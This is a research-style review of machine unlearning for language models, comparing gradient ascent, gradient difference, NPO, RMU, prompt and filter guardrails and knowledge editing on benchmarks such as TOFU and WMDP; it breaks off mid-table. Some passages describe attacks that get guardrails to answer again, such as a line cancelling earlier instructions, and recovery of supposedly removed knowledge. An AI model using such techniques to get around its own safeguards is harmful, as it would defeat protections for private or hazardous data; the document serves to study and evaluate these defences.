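# Do newer language model unlearning methods beat well-tuned simple baselines?

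## The simple methods, the newer ones and the claims to be tested

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. There are both legal and safety reasons to do this with large language models. They memorize private details and copyrighted text and can reproduce them, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to demand the deletion of their data. Some of what a model learns about biology could also help somebody build a weapon. Retraining without the unwanted data would solve these problems, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request.

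Researchers have proposed many unlearning methods that need less compute than retraining. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers published since 2021 and compared 18 benchmarks. A typical paper proposes a new training loss and reports that it beats a few standard baselines, usually gradient ascent, gradient difference and negative preference optimization. A guardrail baseline needs even less compute, because it blocks the unwanted topic with a prompt or filter and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The reported wins leave open whether the new methods would still do better if researchers tuned the baselines as carefully. Testing this requires a precise account of what the methods do and what counts as doing better.

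### The task

An unlearning problem starts with a model trained on a dataset and a request to remove the influence of part of that data, called the forget set. The rest, or in practice a sample of it, is the retain set, and the model should perform on it as it did before. The ideal outcome is the retrained model, which the same training would have produced from the retain set alone.

By this standard, a model can unlearn too much as well as too little. A model that never saw an author's biography will still answer questions about her fluently but wrongly, and will occasionally guess right. An unlearned model that answers the same questions with strings of repeated words no longer behaves like the retrained model. This over-unlearning is a privacy failure because the odd behaviour reveals exactly which data somebody wanted removed.

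Full-size language models normally have no retrained model to be compared with. Qiu and colleagues call retraining generally infeasible at that scale and settle for the looser goal that the model should no longer memorize the forget set and should keep everything else. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by using a small task. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors and fine-tuned ordinary models on all 200. The models must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The base model knows nothing about these authors before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning it on only the remaining ones gives a true retrained model and takes little compute.

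### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. Gradient ascent (GA) raises that loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

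The idea behind GA is that training in reverse should roughly undo the training. GA has hardly any settings beyond the learning rate and the number of steps, but both matter a great deal because the loss has no lower bound. An answer's log-probability can keep falling indefinitely, and GA gives an answer the model can no longer produce the same weight as one it still has memorized. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, named the result catastrophic collapse. In their runs, the model briefly moved closer to the retrained one, then overshot it and ended up producing gibberish. On the smallest TOFU task, GA performed best after six gradient steps and declined drastically afterwards. They add that the right stopping point varies from case to case without a discernible pattern.

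Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

The retain weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. If $\lambda$ is small, the method behaves much like plain GA and can collapse in the same way. If it is very large, the model trains mostly on the retain set and keeps what it should lose. Some codebases put a weight on each term, but only the ratio matters, because the usual optimizer, AdamW, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. The version in the TOFU paper has no weight, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 1$. Maini and colleagues offered it as a weak starting point for others to improve on, so they had no particular reason to look for a better value.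 Later papers often kept $\lambda = 1$ anyway.

### What NPO changes

Zhang and colleagues built negative preference optimization (NPO) from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They dropped the preferred answer and treated every forget-set answer as a rejected one. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the probability of the answer relative to the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that $r = 1$ when unlearning begins and shrinks as the answer fades. The loss is

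$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Unlike the GA loss, it cannot fall below zero. What $\beta$ does becomes clear from the gradient. For a single example, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right) = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1+r^{\beta}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\, r^{\beta}.$$

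Since $r^\beta = e^{\beta \log r}$, its gradient is $\beta\, r^\beta\, \nabla_\theta \log r$. The original model does not change during unlearning, so $\nabla_\theta \log r$ is simply $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. The two factors of $\beta$ cancel and leave

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

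Without the fraction, this is the gradient of GA. NPO is therefore gradient ascent with a weight on each example, and the weight falls as the model unlearns the example. At the first step, $r = 1$ and the weight is 1 for any $\beta$, so NPO starts in the same direction as GA and diverges from it only later.

How soon the weight falls depends on $\beta$. Suppose an answer has become a tenth as likely as it was, so $r = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $r^\beta \approx 0.79$ and the weight is about 0.89, which barely slows the forgetting. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is $0.2/1.1$, or about 0.18. The table gives the weight at three stages of forgetting.

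| Setting | r = 0.1 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.000000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| NPO, β = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.00006 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.000000002 |

The last column is less exotic than it looks. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, and if each token of a 30-token answer becomes half as likely, $r$ is already about one in a billion. So a given $\beta$ brakes much earlier on long answers than on short ones, and a value that suits one benchmark may not suit another. (SimNPO, a later variant, normalizes by length.)

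As $\beta$ goes to zero, $r^\beta$ goes to 1 for any fixed $r$, so the weight goes to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The same result follows from the loss. For small $\beta$, $r^\beta \approx 1 + \beta\log r$, so $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log r$. The first term is constant in $\theta$ and doesn't affect the gradient, and the second is the gradient ascent loss apart from a term that does not depend on $\theta$.

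GradDiff is the $\beta \to 0$ limit of NPO when both include a retain term, as they nearly always do. This makes comparisons between "simple" and "newer" methods harder to interpret, because the two labels partly describe different settings of one family. An NPO search that includes very small $\beta$ should find something about as good as GradDiff, given the same learning rates, retain weights and stopping points. If NPO still loses by a wide margin, the first thing to check is whether the search was too narrow or too coarse. GradDiff has no setting that reproduces NPO at $\beta = 1$, although early stopping can partly replace the way NPO slows its updates.

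Papers also disagree on the default $\beta$ for NPO, so runs listed as "NPO" in results tables can differ substantially. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used $\beta = 0.9$, which it described as the original paper's default. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used $\beta = 0.1$, taken from the defaults of a widely used code library. At $r = 0.1$, the weights are 0.22 and 0.89 respectively, so the method still pushes about four times as hard with the second setting.

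The retain weight also matters for NPO. When Zhang and colleagues, who invented the method, raised the weight from 0 to 5 on the task of forgetting 20 authors, performance on everything else improved throughout. To their surprise, forgetting also improved up to a weight of 2, then got worse. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes its content, which is roughly how a retrained model answers.

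### Benchmarks and measures

Most of the comparisons use one or more of four benchmarks. TOFU, which is built on invented authors, has been in use the longest and is still current: *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports results on it with the same two base models that the TOFU paper used. MUSE tests the removal of news articles or copyrighted books from a fine-tuned model, checking for verbatim recall, the ability to answer questions about the content, and privacy leaks. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. A good method lowers the model's score on these questions without reducing its general ability. RWKU tests the removal of knowledge about real public figures from an off-the-shelf model.

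In TOFU and MUSE, the model is first fine-tuned on the knowledge to be unlearned, so the unlearned model can be compared with one retrained without that knowledge. WMDP and RWKU target knowledge learned in pretraining, so in practice there is no retrained model to compare against, which makes over-unlearning hard to detect.

The usual scores on TOFU are model utility and forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which come from applying three measures to each of three sets of questions. The measures are the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the true one, and the probability of true answers relative to false ones. The sets of questions cover the retained invented authors, real authors and world facts. One low score pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average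 of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48.

Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer. They compute this ratio for both models, then run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. A high p-value is good because it means the test does not detect a difference between the models, and the usual pass mark is 0.05. A model that has unlearned nothing can score around $10^{-19}$.

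Gains on such a scale need careful reading. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) claims improvements in the trade-off between forgetting and retaining of up to eleven orders of magnitude over earlier methods. A p-value that climbs from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-4}$ has improved by eleven orders of magnitude and still fails the test. That need not describe this paper's gains, but the size of the multiple alone does not rule it out. (The method, incidentally, is gradient difference itself, stabilized by passing the added weights through a bounded function such as a sine.)

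Extraction strength (ES) looks at memorization answer by answer. Give the model the question and the opening of the true answer, and find the shortest opening from which it completes the rest exactly. If that opening is $k$ tokens of an answer $|y|$ tokens long, then

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}.$$

One of the TOFU answers reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which is ten tokens if each word counts as one. A model that can finish the sentence from "Carmen Montenegro" has an ES of 0.8. A model that must be given everything up to "genre of" scores only 0.2, even though it supplies the one real fact in the sentence. A model that must also be given "Historical" before it adds "Fiction" scores 0.1, and a model never trained on this author could easily do the same. So a low ES does not prove that the fact is gone, and a score of zero may be lower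 than the retrained model's.

Two studies that compared metrics nonetheless favoured ES. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tested whether five metrics still ranked unlearned models in the same order after jailbreak prompts, probes of the models' inner layers, a little retraining and random noise in the text. ES was the most consistent. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, put twelve metrics through different tests and also ranked ES first.

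Membership inference is the standard test for privacy. An attacker uses the model's confidence to try to tell forget-set examples from similar text the model wasn't trained on. The score is the probability that the model is more confident on a randomly picked forget-set example than on a randomly picked unseen one. The ideal score is 0.5, which means the attacker is guessing, and the original model scores above that. An over-unlearned model can score well below 0.5 because it is less confident on the forget set than on unseen text, and an attacker can use that difference to identify the examples just as reliably. The test needs either unseen examples that closely match the forget set or a retrained model to calibrate against, and usually neither is available outside a benchmark.

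### Three claims that run together

The simple methods' poor reputation goes back to the TOFU paper. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors in the dataset, none of the paper's four baselines reached a forget quality of 0.05. On the larger tasks, the models that scored well had become useless for anything else. Two years later, the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still places gradient ascent and gradient difference consistently below the threshold it applies on TOFU.

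NPO then did clearly better in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. With 10% of the authors to forget, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed 0.05 and largely kept its utility. They also proved that, for a simple logistic model, GA drifts from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps while NPO drifts only logarithmically, which gives a reason to expect NPO to be more stable. The benchmark result is weaker evidence than it seems, because every method on TOFU ran at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, copied from the TOFU paper. The same team had noted in its experiments on synthetic data that GA methods are sensitive to the learning rate, and had searched over it there. They did score each method on TOFU at its best epoch, so the comparison was not careless, but it shows only that NPO beats gradient difference at the inherited learning rate.

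*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) proposes unlearning through differences of logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. It reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest TOFU task with almost no loss of utility, whereas NPO, the closest method in forget quality, lost 17% of its utility on average. However, all baselines with a retain term ran at an inherited retain weight of 1, and the paper that introduced NPO had found higher utility and better forgetting at a weight of 2. We don't know how much of the 17% a better weight would have recovered, but the earlier result suggests it would have recovered some.

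Wang, Han and colleagues made this kind of doubt their thesis. They argue that, with proper hyperparameters, many earlier methods improve remarkably and variants of gradient ascent could outperform more advanced methods. People who cite such results tend to draw one of three conclusions, often without noticing which.

The boldest claim is that simple baselines beat newer methods. Here, "simple" covers gradient difference, NPO and guardrails. NPO qualifies because it adds one hyperparameter to gradient ascent and needs no new data or components. A comparison supports this claim only if one of these baselines scores better than a newer method on a stated measure, with both run at fair settings.

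A separate claim is that older methods, simple or not, beat newer ones once tuned. The most important case is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which was introduced with the WMDP benchmark in 2024. RMU changes the model's internal activations at a chosen layer rather than directly changing the probability of an answer. On forget text, it pushes the activations towards a random vector multiplied by a steering coefficient; on retain text, it keeps them close to those of the original model. The user has to choose the layer and the coefficient, and the right choices depend on the model. RMU is old by the standards of the field but not simple, so when it beats a newer method, as it does in several comparisons, the result supports the claim about older methods but not the one about simple baselines.

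The mildest claim is that tuning shrinks the gaps between methods, which can be true even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose a new method scores 0.60 and gradient difference scores 0.20 at inherited settings. If a search over learning rates and retain weights raises gradient difference to 0.55 and leaves the new method at 0.60, the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.05, but the new method still ranks higher. Testing this claim therefore requires scores for both methods from before and after tuning.

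All three depend on what "tuned" means. A method is well tuned when someone has searched over its own hyperparameters on the benchmark being used. The search budget is the number of configurations tried before reporting a result. Equal budgets are fairer than unequal ones, but they do not make searches equally thorough. For NPO, trying three values each of learning rate, retain weight and $\beta$ takes 27 runs. Gradient difference has no $\beta$, so 27 runs are enough to try nine learning rates at each of three retain weights.

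## Prompts, filters and knowledge editing as baselines

Tuning a guardrail means wording a prompt and choosing a filter, rather than searching over learning rates and retain weights. These settings are very easy to change. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested guardrails on three benchmarks designed for fine-tuning. They assumed that users reach the model only through an API, without access to its weights, and that nobody tries to trick it. Their prompts took some trial and error. When they compared scores with trained models, they used the figures from the original papers and did not retune those models.

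### Where the 2024 prompts and filters won and lost

For the Who's Harry Potter benchmark, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B in 2023 to forget the novels. GPT-4 grades the model's answers to 300 questions from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. Thaker and colleagues instead put a short instruction before every question, telling the model to unlearn the series, answer as if it had never known it, and not mention the unlearning. This halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning did better. In one failed answer, the model wrote that it wasn't sure it had heard of a potion that gives the drinker another person's appearance, then named Polyjuice Potion.

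Larger models followed the instruction better. Llama-2-13B with the prompt scored lower on familiarity than the 7B model after 20 steps of fine-tuning, and GPT-4 with the prompt beat all the Llama-2 models, fine-tuned or not. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are between different models. Fine-tuning beat the prompt on the only model that received both.

The Harry Potter prompt also lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense test with four options per question, from 0.577 to 0.189, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning the model for 120 steps instead lowered it only to 0.557. Scores on two other general tests hardly changed with the prompt, so the harm depends on the question format, which an operator who adds such a prompt to every query can't control.

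On TOFU, the fine-tuned model gave the same answers with the prompt as without it. Thaker and colleagues turned to output filters, which check an answer before the user sees it. With GPT-4 as the filter, the system withheld 92% to 98% of answers about the forgotten authors and still answered over 99% of the other questions correctly. A plain search for the authors' names did about as well, withholding all the answers when 2 authors were to be forgotten and 92% when there were 20, with no errors on questions about the retained authors. The search works because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, but few real deletion requests would be so simple. The trained methods are scored on model utility and forget quality instead, so these percentages don't show whether the filters beat them.

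The WMDP benchmark allows a direct comparison of these baselines with trained unlearning methods. The prompt read: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." The filter checked the question because the answer was a single letter, which left nothing for an output filter to check. It used Llama-2-7B to classify whether each question suited a general college exam in biology or computer science. If not, the main model was instructed to give a random wrong answer. An extra check let questions on unrelated subjects through. The table also includes a small classifier that Thaker and colleagues trained on half of the benchmark's questions and tested on the other half. SSD, one of the trained methods, dampens the weights that matter most for the forget set. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25.

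| Method | Biology (lower is better) | Cybersecurity (lower) | Chemistry (lower) | Virology exam (higher) | Computer security exam (higher) | General knowledge, MMLU (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 58.1 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 57.1 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 66.0 | 46.1 |
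| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 56.6 |
| Trained classifier | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 54.1 |

The filter clearly beats SSD, forgetting about as much while scoring 16 points higher on general knowledge. RMU forgets far more biology and cybersecurity than the filter, but it also wipes out ordinary virology, which the filter mostly spares. The filter's ten-point lead in chemistry means little, because RMU scores the same there as the original model. The classifier comes closest to forgetting hazardous material while keeping ordinary knowledge, since it matches RMU on biology and leaves virology nearly intact. However, its training questions had the same format as the test. When Thaker and colleagues trained it on the scientific articles that come with WMDP instead, it did no better than chance.

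In this study, the filter beat SSD, and it beat RMU on one of the two measures, which supports the claim that simple baselines beat newer methods. The results for prompts don't support the claim, because prompts lost or tied in nearly every comparison of forgetting.

### What the tests cannot see

A simple prompt or filter can come this close because the benchmarks score only a model's answers and never examine its weights. A model with a filter can therefore be scored in the same way as a fine-tuned one. Thaker and colleagues concluded that anyone who prefers fine-tuning should either explain why or use measures that can distinguish the two approaches. Several of them later developed this complaint in a position paper on weak benchmarks.

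Some output tests are stricter. Thaker and colleagues concede that their filters would fail TOFU's forget quality test without further work, because a filtered model refuses where a retrained one would guess. They reply that an outsider has no retrained model to compare with. But an outsider could ask about an author who doesn't exist. If the model invents a biography for that author but refuses to answer about another, the refusal reveals that someone requested a deletion, just as over-unlearning does.

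The usual objection to prompting is that the knowledge stays in the model's weights and comes back when somebody runs the model without the prompt or gets around its instructions. How much this matters depends on how the model is used.

Guardrails such as prompts and filters don't change the model's weights. If the developer publishes those weights, anyone who downloads the model can leave the guardrails out, so they don't stop a stranger from getting hazardous biology from it. They also fail where a law or contract requires the data's influence to be removed from the model itself. Formal definitions of unlearning require this, so guardrails don't meet them. It is less settled whether privacy law requires it, and Thaker and colleagues think neither fine-tuning nor guardrails have been shown to comply.

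The objection is weak for a model behind an API with ordinary users. A publisher who wants a chatbot to stop reciting a novel cares about what the chatbot prints. A filter can block the recited text, and the operator can install it the same day and keep it until a retrained model is ready. If some users are hostile, the objection is strong against an instruction in the prompt, because a user can write a counter-instruction. It is weaker against a separate filter that the user's text cannot switch off.

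Thaker and colleagues also argue that deletion requests only make sense for models behind an API, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. That is true of past releases, but a developer can still honour a request before publishing the next model. Their better point is that fine-tuning often leaves the knowledge recoverable too. Other researchers extracted Harry Potter material from the model that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget it. Recoverability is therefore a reason to prefer a trained method only if that method resists such attempts.

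### Guardrails beside trained methods in 2026

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, attacked several guardrails on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B. One was in-context unlearning, which Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju proposed in 2023 for classification tasks. Their method shows the model forget-set examples with wrong labels in the prompt, without changing its weights. In the version for TOFU, the prompt contains six questions about the author to be forgotten, each followed by a refusal, and then the user's question. Yang and colleagues attacked it by inserting two questions about other authors with correct answers, to get the model to answer again. Another guardrail was a plain instruction to know nothing about the author, which they attacked by adding a line cancelling the earlier requirements. The table gives the share of forget-set questions that each system caught when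 20 authors had to be forgotten.

| Method | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| In-context unlearning | 77.8% | 31.4% |
| Plain instruction | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| Name filter | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Name filter plus check of the answer | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Yang and colleagues' trained method | 100% | 100% |

The instructions fail and the filters hold up, as the objection would predict. But the test favored the guardrails, because the prompt for each forget question already named the right author and retained questions were sent with no prompt. The guardrails therefore kept the original model's retention score of 7.456 by construction, which is higher than any trained method in the comparison scored. The older methods ranged from 5.361 for gradient difference to 6.996 for SimNPO, and Yang and colleagues' own method reached 7.433. The filter, which Yang and colleagues assume to be perfect,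 still misses about one question in twenty, presumably because those questions don't name the author. The results don't establish a winner on forgetting, because the paper gives detection rates for the guardrails and a different composite score for most of the trained methods.

The method that beat the guardrails on detection contains a guardrail of its own. It relies on a quantity called free energy, computed from the raw scores $z_v$ that the model gives to every possible next token $v$:

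$$E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}.$$

The energy is low when some token has a very high score, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the model has an answer. Training raises the energy on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. At run time, the system computes each answer's energy and replaces the answer with a stock refusal if the energy is above a threshold. The method is more than a filter because training changes the weights, but its perfect detection rate measures how well the filter works on a model trained to work with that filter.

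In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) try to build a better guardrail without changing the model's weights. Their system groups similar examples in the forget set into clusters and has a language model write one refusal rule for each cluster. It then keeps only the rules and the cluster centres, discarding the examples. A new question that is far from every centre gets a normal answer. If it is close to one, the language model checks whether any of the three nearest rules applies.

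On WMDP with Qwen3-14B, ICCU refused 94% to 96% of the hazardous questions and 3% of MMLU. The 2024 filter of Thaker and colleagues, with its prompts unchanged, refused 47% to 76% of the hazardous questions and 28% of MMLU. The two did not start level. The request sizes that Pan and Wang give for WMDP are those of the benchmark's own question sets, so ICCU apparently built its rules from the same questions on which they tested it. They also set the distance threshold so that at least 95% of the examples in each request would fall inside it. The old filter had seen none of this. On TOFU, where learning from the forget questions is normal, Pan and Wang also ran a simple classifier adapted from the 2024 study. With 20 authors to forget, it refused every forget question and no retained ones, against 92.5% and 0.6% for ICCU on the same Llama-3-8B model. ICCU earned its extra machinery only when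 the language changed: in Russian the classifier caught 11% of the forget questions and ICCU 94.5%. (In Chinese, ICCU also refused 28% of the questions it should have answered.)

On the 20-author task, the share of retained questions that ICCU refused ranged from 2% to 57% across five embedding models, which measure the distances, and eight cluster counts. Pan and Wang nevertheless call ICCU robust to both choices. Guardrails can need tuning too, and Pan and Wang tested a range of settings for ICCU but only a single inherited prompt for the older guardrail.

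The same study compares ICCU with trained methods, and its scores show how completely a multiple-choice test reduces unlearning to spotting the right questions. Suppose a system refuses a share $c$ of the questions and the evaluator replaces each refusal with a random letter. If the original accuracy is $A$ and doesn't depend on which questions the system refuses, the new accuracy is

$$A' = \frac{c}{4} + (1-c)A.$$

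On the chemistry questions, Qwen3-14B starts at an accuracy of $A = 0.591$, and the version of ICCU that checks the rules and answers in a single call refuses 96.6% of them. The formula gives 0.262, which matches the accuracy that Pan and Wang report. On MMLU, with $A = 0.747$ and 2.8% refused, it gives 0.733, which also matches. The model's chemistry knowledge is unchanged, and Pan and Wang say that it remains in the weights.

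The trained methods did much worse. Gradient ascent and NPO brought the hazardous scores down to about chance, but MMLU fell to about chance too (0.239 and 0.251). RMU kept an MMLU score of 0.599. O³, which was designed for requests that arrive one after another, kept 0.619 and forgot about as much as ICCU. These results are a poor guide to what the methods can do, because Pan and Wang describe no search over the trained methods' settings and applied each method three times in a row, once per subject. On Llama-3-8B, RMU's MMLU score dropped from 0.606 to 0.264, whereas it fell by one point in the WMDP paper's own run. Repeated training or unsuitable settings may have caused the larger drop, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

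Repeated requests are nonetheless difficult for trained methods, and for some guardrails too. In the 2024 study, Llama-2-7B worked acceptably as an output filter with 2 names on its list, leaving 75% of the retained questions correctly answered. That fell to 10% with 10 names and was 21% with 20, because the filter blocked almost everything. ICCU avoids this by looking up only the nearest rules, so the prompt stays short as the list grows. Pan and Wang gave it 20 successive requests of 5 authors each. By the end it held 400 rules and still refused 97% of the questions from the first request, while wrong refusals on the other authors rose from 2% to 5%. They didn't run a trained method through the same requests, so the test shows that a guardrail can handle a long series but not how much better than training it would be.

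### An edit towards a refusal

Knowledge editing lies between guardrails and the usual unlearning losses. Editing methods correct single facts in a model, such as the name of a president who has left office. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, observed that the new answer can just as well be "I don't know". If $f_0$ is the original model, the edited model $f$ should satisfy

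$$f(x) = \begin{cases}\text{a refusal} & \text{if } x \text{ is in the forget set,}\\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An unmodified editing method can then make the model give the replacement answer. This target is also more definite than that of gradient ascent, which doesn't specify what the model should answer instead.

Of the five editing methods Li and colleagues tried, AlphaEdit and WISE stood out. AlphaEdit changes a weight matrix $W$ that the model uses as a kind of lookup table, in which an internal signal $k$ (the key) retrieves the value $Wk$. It adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$, restricted so that $\Delta k = 0$ for keys belonging to knowledge it should preserve. Those keys still retrieve the same values, because $(W+\Delta)k = Wk$. WISE copies one layer, trains the edits into the copy, and sends a question to the copy only if it resembles an edited one. Both methods limit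 how far an edit spreads, which matters as much for unlearning as for editing.

Li and colleagues used two test sets. The first has questions about real authors and world facts, which the models had learned in pretraining, with 40 to forget. The second, PISTOL, has questions about invented contracts. The models were first fine-tuned on these contracts, then made to forget 20 of the questions. The summary score is one minus the overlap with the true answer on the forget set, plus the overlap on the retain set. A model with the same overlap on both sets scores 1, so an untouched model and a ruined one both score about 1. The table gives this score for the two best editing methods and for two unlearning methods, gradient difference and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the old answer.

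| Method | Real facts, Llama-2-7B | Real facts, Mistral-7B | Contracts, Llama-2-7B | Contracts, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| DPO | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

Li and colleagues conclude that WISE and AlphaEdit are strong baselines, especially for pretrained knowledge. The Llama-2 results for real facts support this. AlphaEdit cut the overlap on forgotten facts from 0.82 to 0.08 and kept it at 0.69 on the rest, while gradient difference reached 0.30 and 0.62. On Mistral, however, gradient difference has the best score for real facts too. Li and colleagues point out that it had the advantage of training on the retain set, which the editing methods did not use.

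On the contracts, editing lost on both models. AlphaEdit erased the forget set from Llama-2 but also most of the retain set, where overlap fell from 1 in the fine-tuned model to 0.25. WISE kept 0.94 of the retained answers, but also 0.68 of those it should have removed. AlphaEdit probably failed because it protects general knowledge and was not set up to protect contracts the model had only just learned. The contract questions are also much more alike than questions about unrelated facts, which makes it harder to change one answer without changing others.

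The older editing methods did worse still. ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite facts in place and which AlphaEdit improves on, left Llama-2 unable to answer almost any question on either dataset. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate codebook, caused little forgetting. In unlearning, unlike in ordinary editing, many questions can share one refusal, so Li and colleagues joined several questions into each ROME or MEMIT edit and needed far fewer edits. With this change, they report, both methods beat all the unlearning baselines on longer lists of questions to forget. For AlphaEdit and WISE, they had the model write a refusal suited to each question, which made the answers more helpful and could also improve forgetting when a user rephrased the question.

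This comparison includes only the unlearning methods from the original TOFU paper, not NPO, SimNPO or RMU. The results therefore support including editing among the baselines, but they don't show whether it beats newer unlearning methods. The objection to prompts also partly applies to editing. AlphaEdit changes the weights that everyone downstream will use, but WISE keeps the original layer next to the edited copy, so anyone who has the model's files can send every question to the original.

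## Gradient difference retuned and compared at equal retention

Wang and colleagues tuned the retain weight of gradient difference, which papers often left at 1, and argued early on that tuning lets older methods rival newer ones. Their study is now dated, since the newest methods in it, NPO and RMU, are from 2024. Later work tested the claim in an open competition, on benchmarks with harder questions, and in a comparison in which Dorna and colleagues gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each.

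The paper first appeared in June 2024 as *Unlearning with Control*, with a more pessimistic conclusion. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent, gradient difference and a variant called KL at default settings. Like gradient difference, KL adds a retain term to gradient ascent, but its term keeps the model's token probabilities on the retain set close to the original model's instead of training on the true answers. They concluded that these methods forget only by damaging the whole model. In one run of gradient difference, the loss on the forget set rose from about 0.08 to 88.8. After 20 steps, the model answered a question about an invented author's latest book with a wrong but plausible title, much as a retrained model would. After 250 steps, it repeated the word "Kuwait".

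The version that appeared at the ICLR conference in April 2025 added NPO, RMU and a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know". It also added the search over settings that the claim about tuned variants of gradient ascent is based on. Another conclusion changed between versions, as the smaller of the two test models was easier to unlearn from in the first but harder in the second.

### Restoring retention before comparing

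A method that removes more of the forget set usually preserves less of the model's other knowledge, so two methods are hard to rank unless one is better at both. Wang and colleagues therefore bring every unlearned model back to roughly the same retention, then compare only how much of the forget set remains in each. They call this framework unlearning with control.

They first unlearn as usual, which turns the original weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ into new weights $\theta$. They keep 400 retain-set questions out of this training so that they can measure retention on questions the method has not seen. Next, they mix the two sets of weights:

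$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second form shows that mixing keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the change that unlearning made. At $\alpha = 1$ nothing is undone, and at $\alpha = 0$ the original model is back. They look for the largest $\alpha$ at which extraction strength (ES) on the retain set stays above a fraction $\tau$ of its original value:

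$$\alpha^* = \max\left\{\alpha : \text{ES}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_\alpha) > \tau\,\text{ES}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_{\text{ref}})\right\}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 0.95 for the smaller model, Phi-1.5, and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. Retention mostly falls as $\alpha$ grows, so a binary search finds $\alpha^*$ quickly. The mixed model's ES is then measured on the forget set.

KL and NPO on Llama-2-7B, with 5% of TOFU to forget, show why the mixing helps.

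| Model | ES on retain set (higher is better) | ES on forget set (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.828 | 0.774 |
| KL, before mixing | 0.199 | 0.000 |
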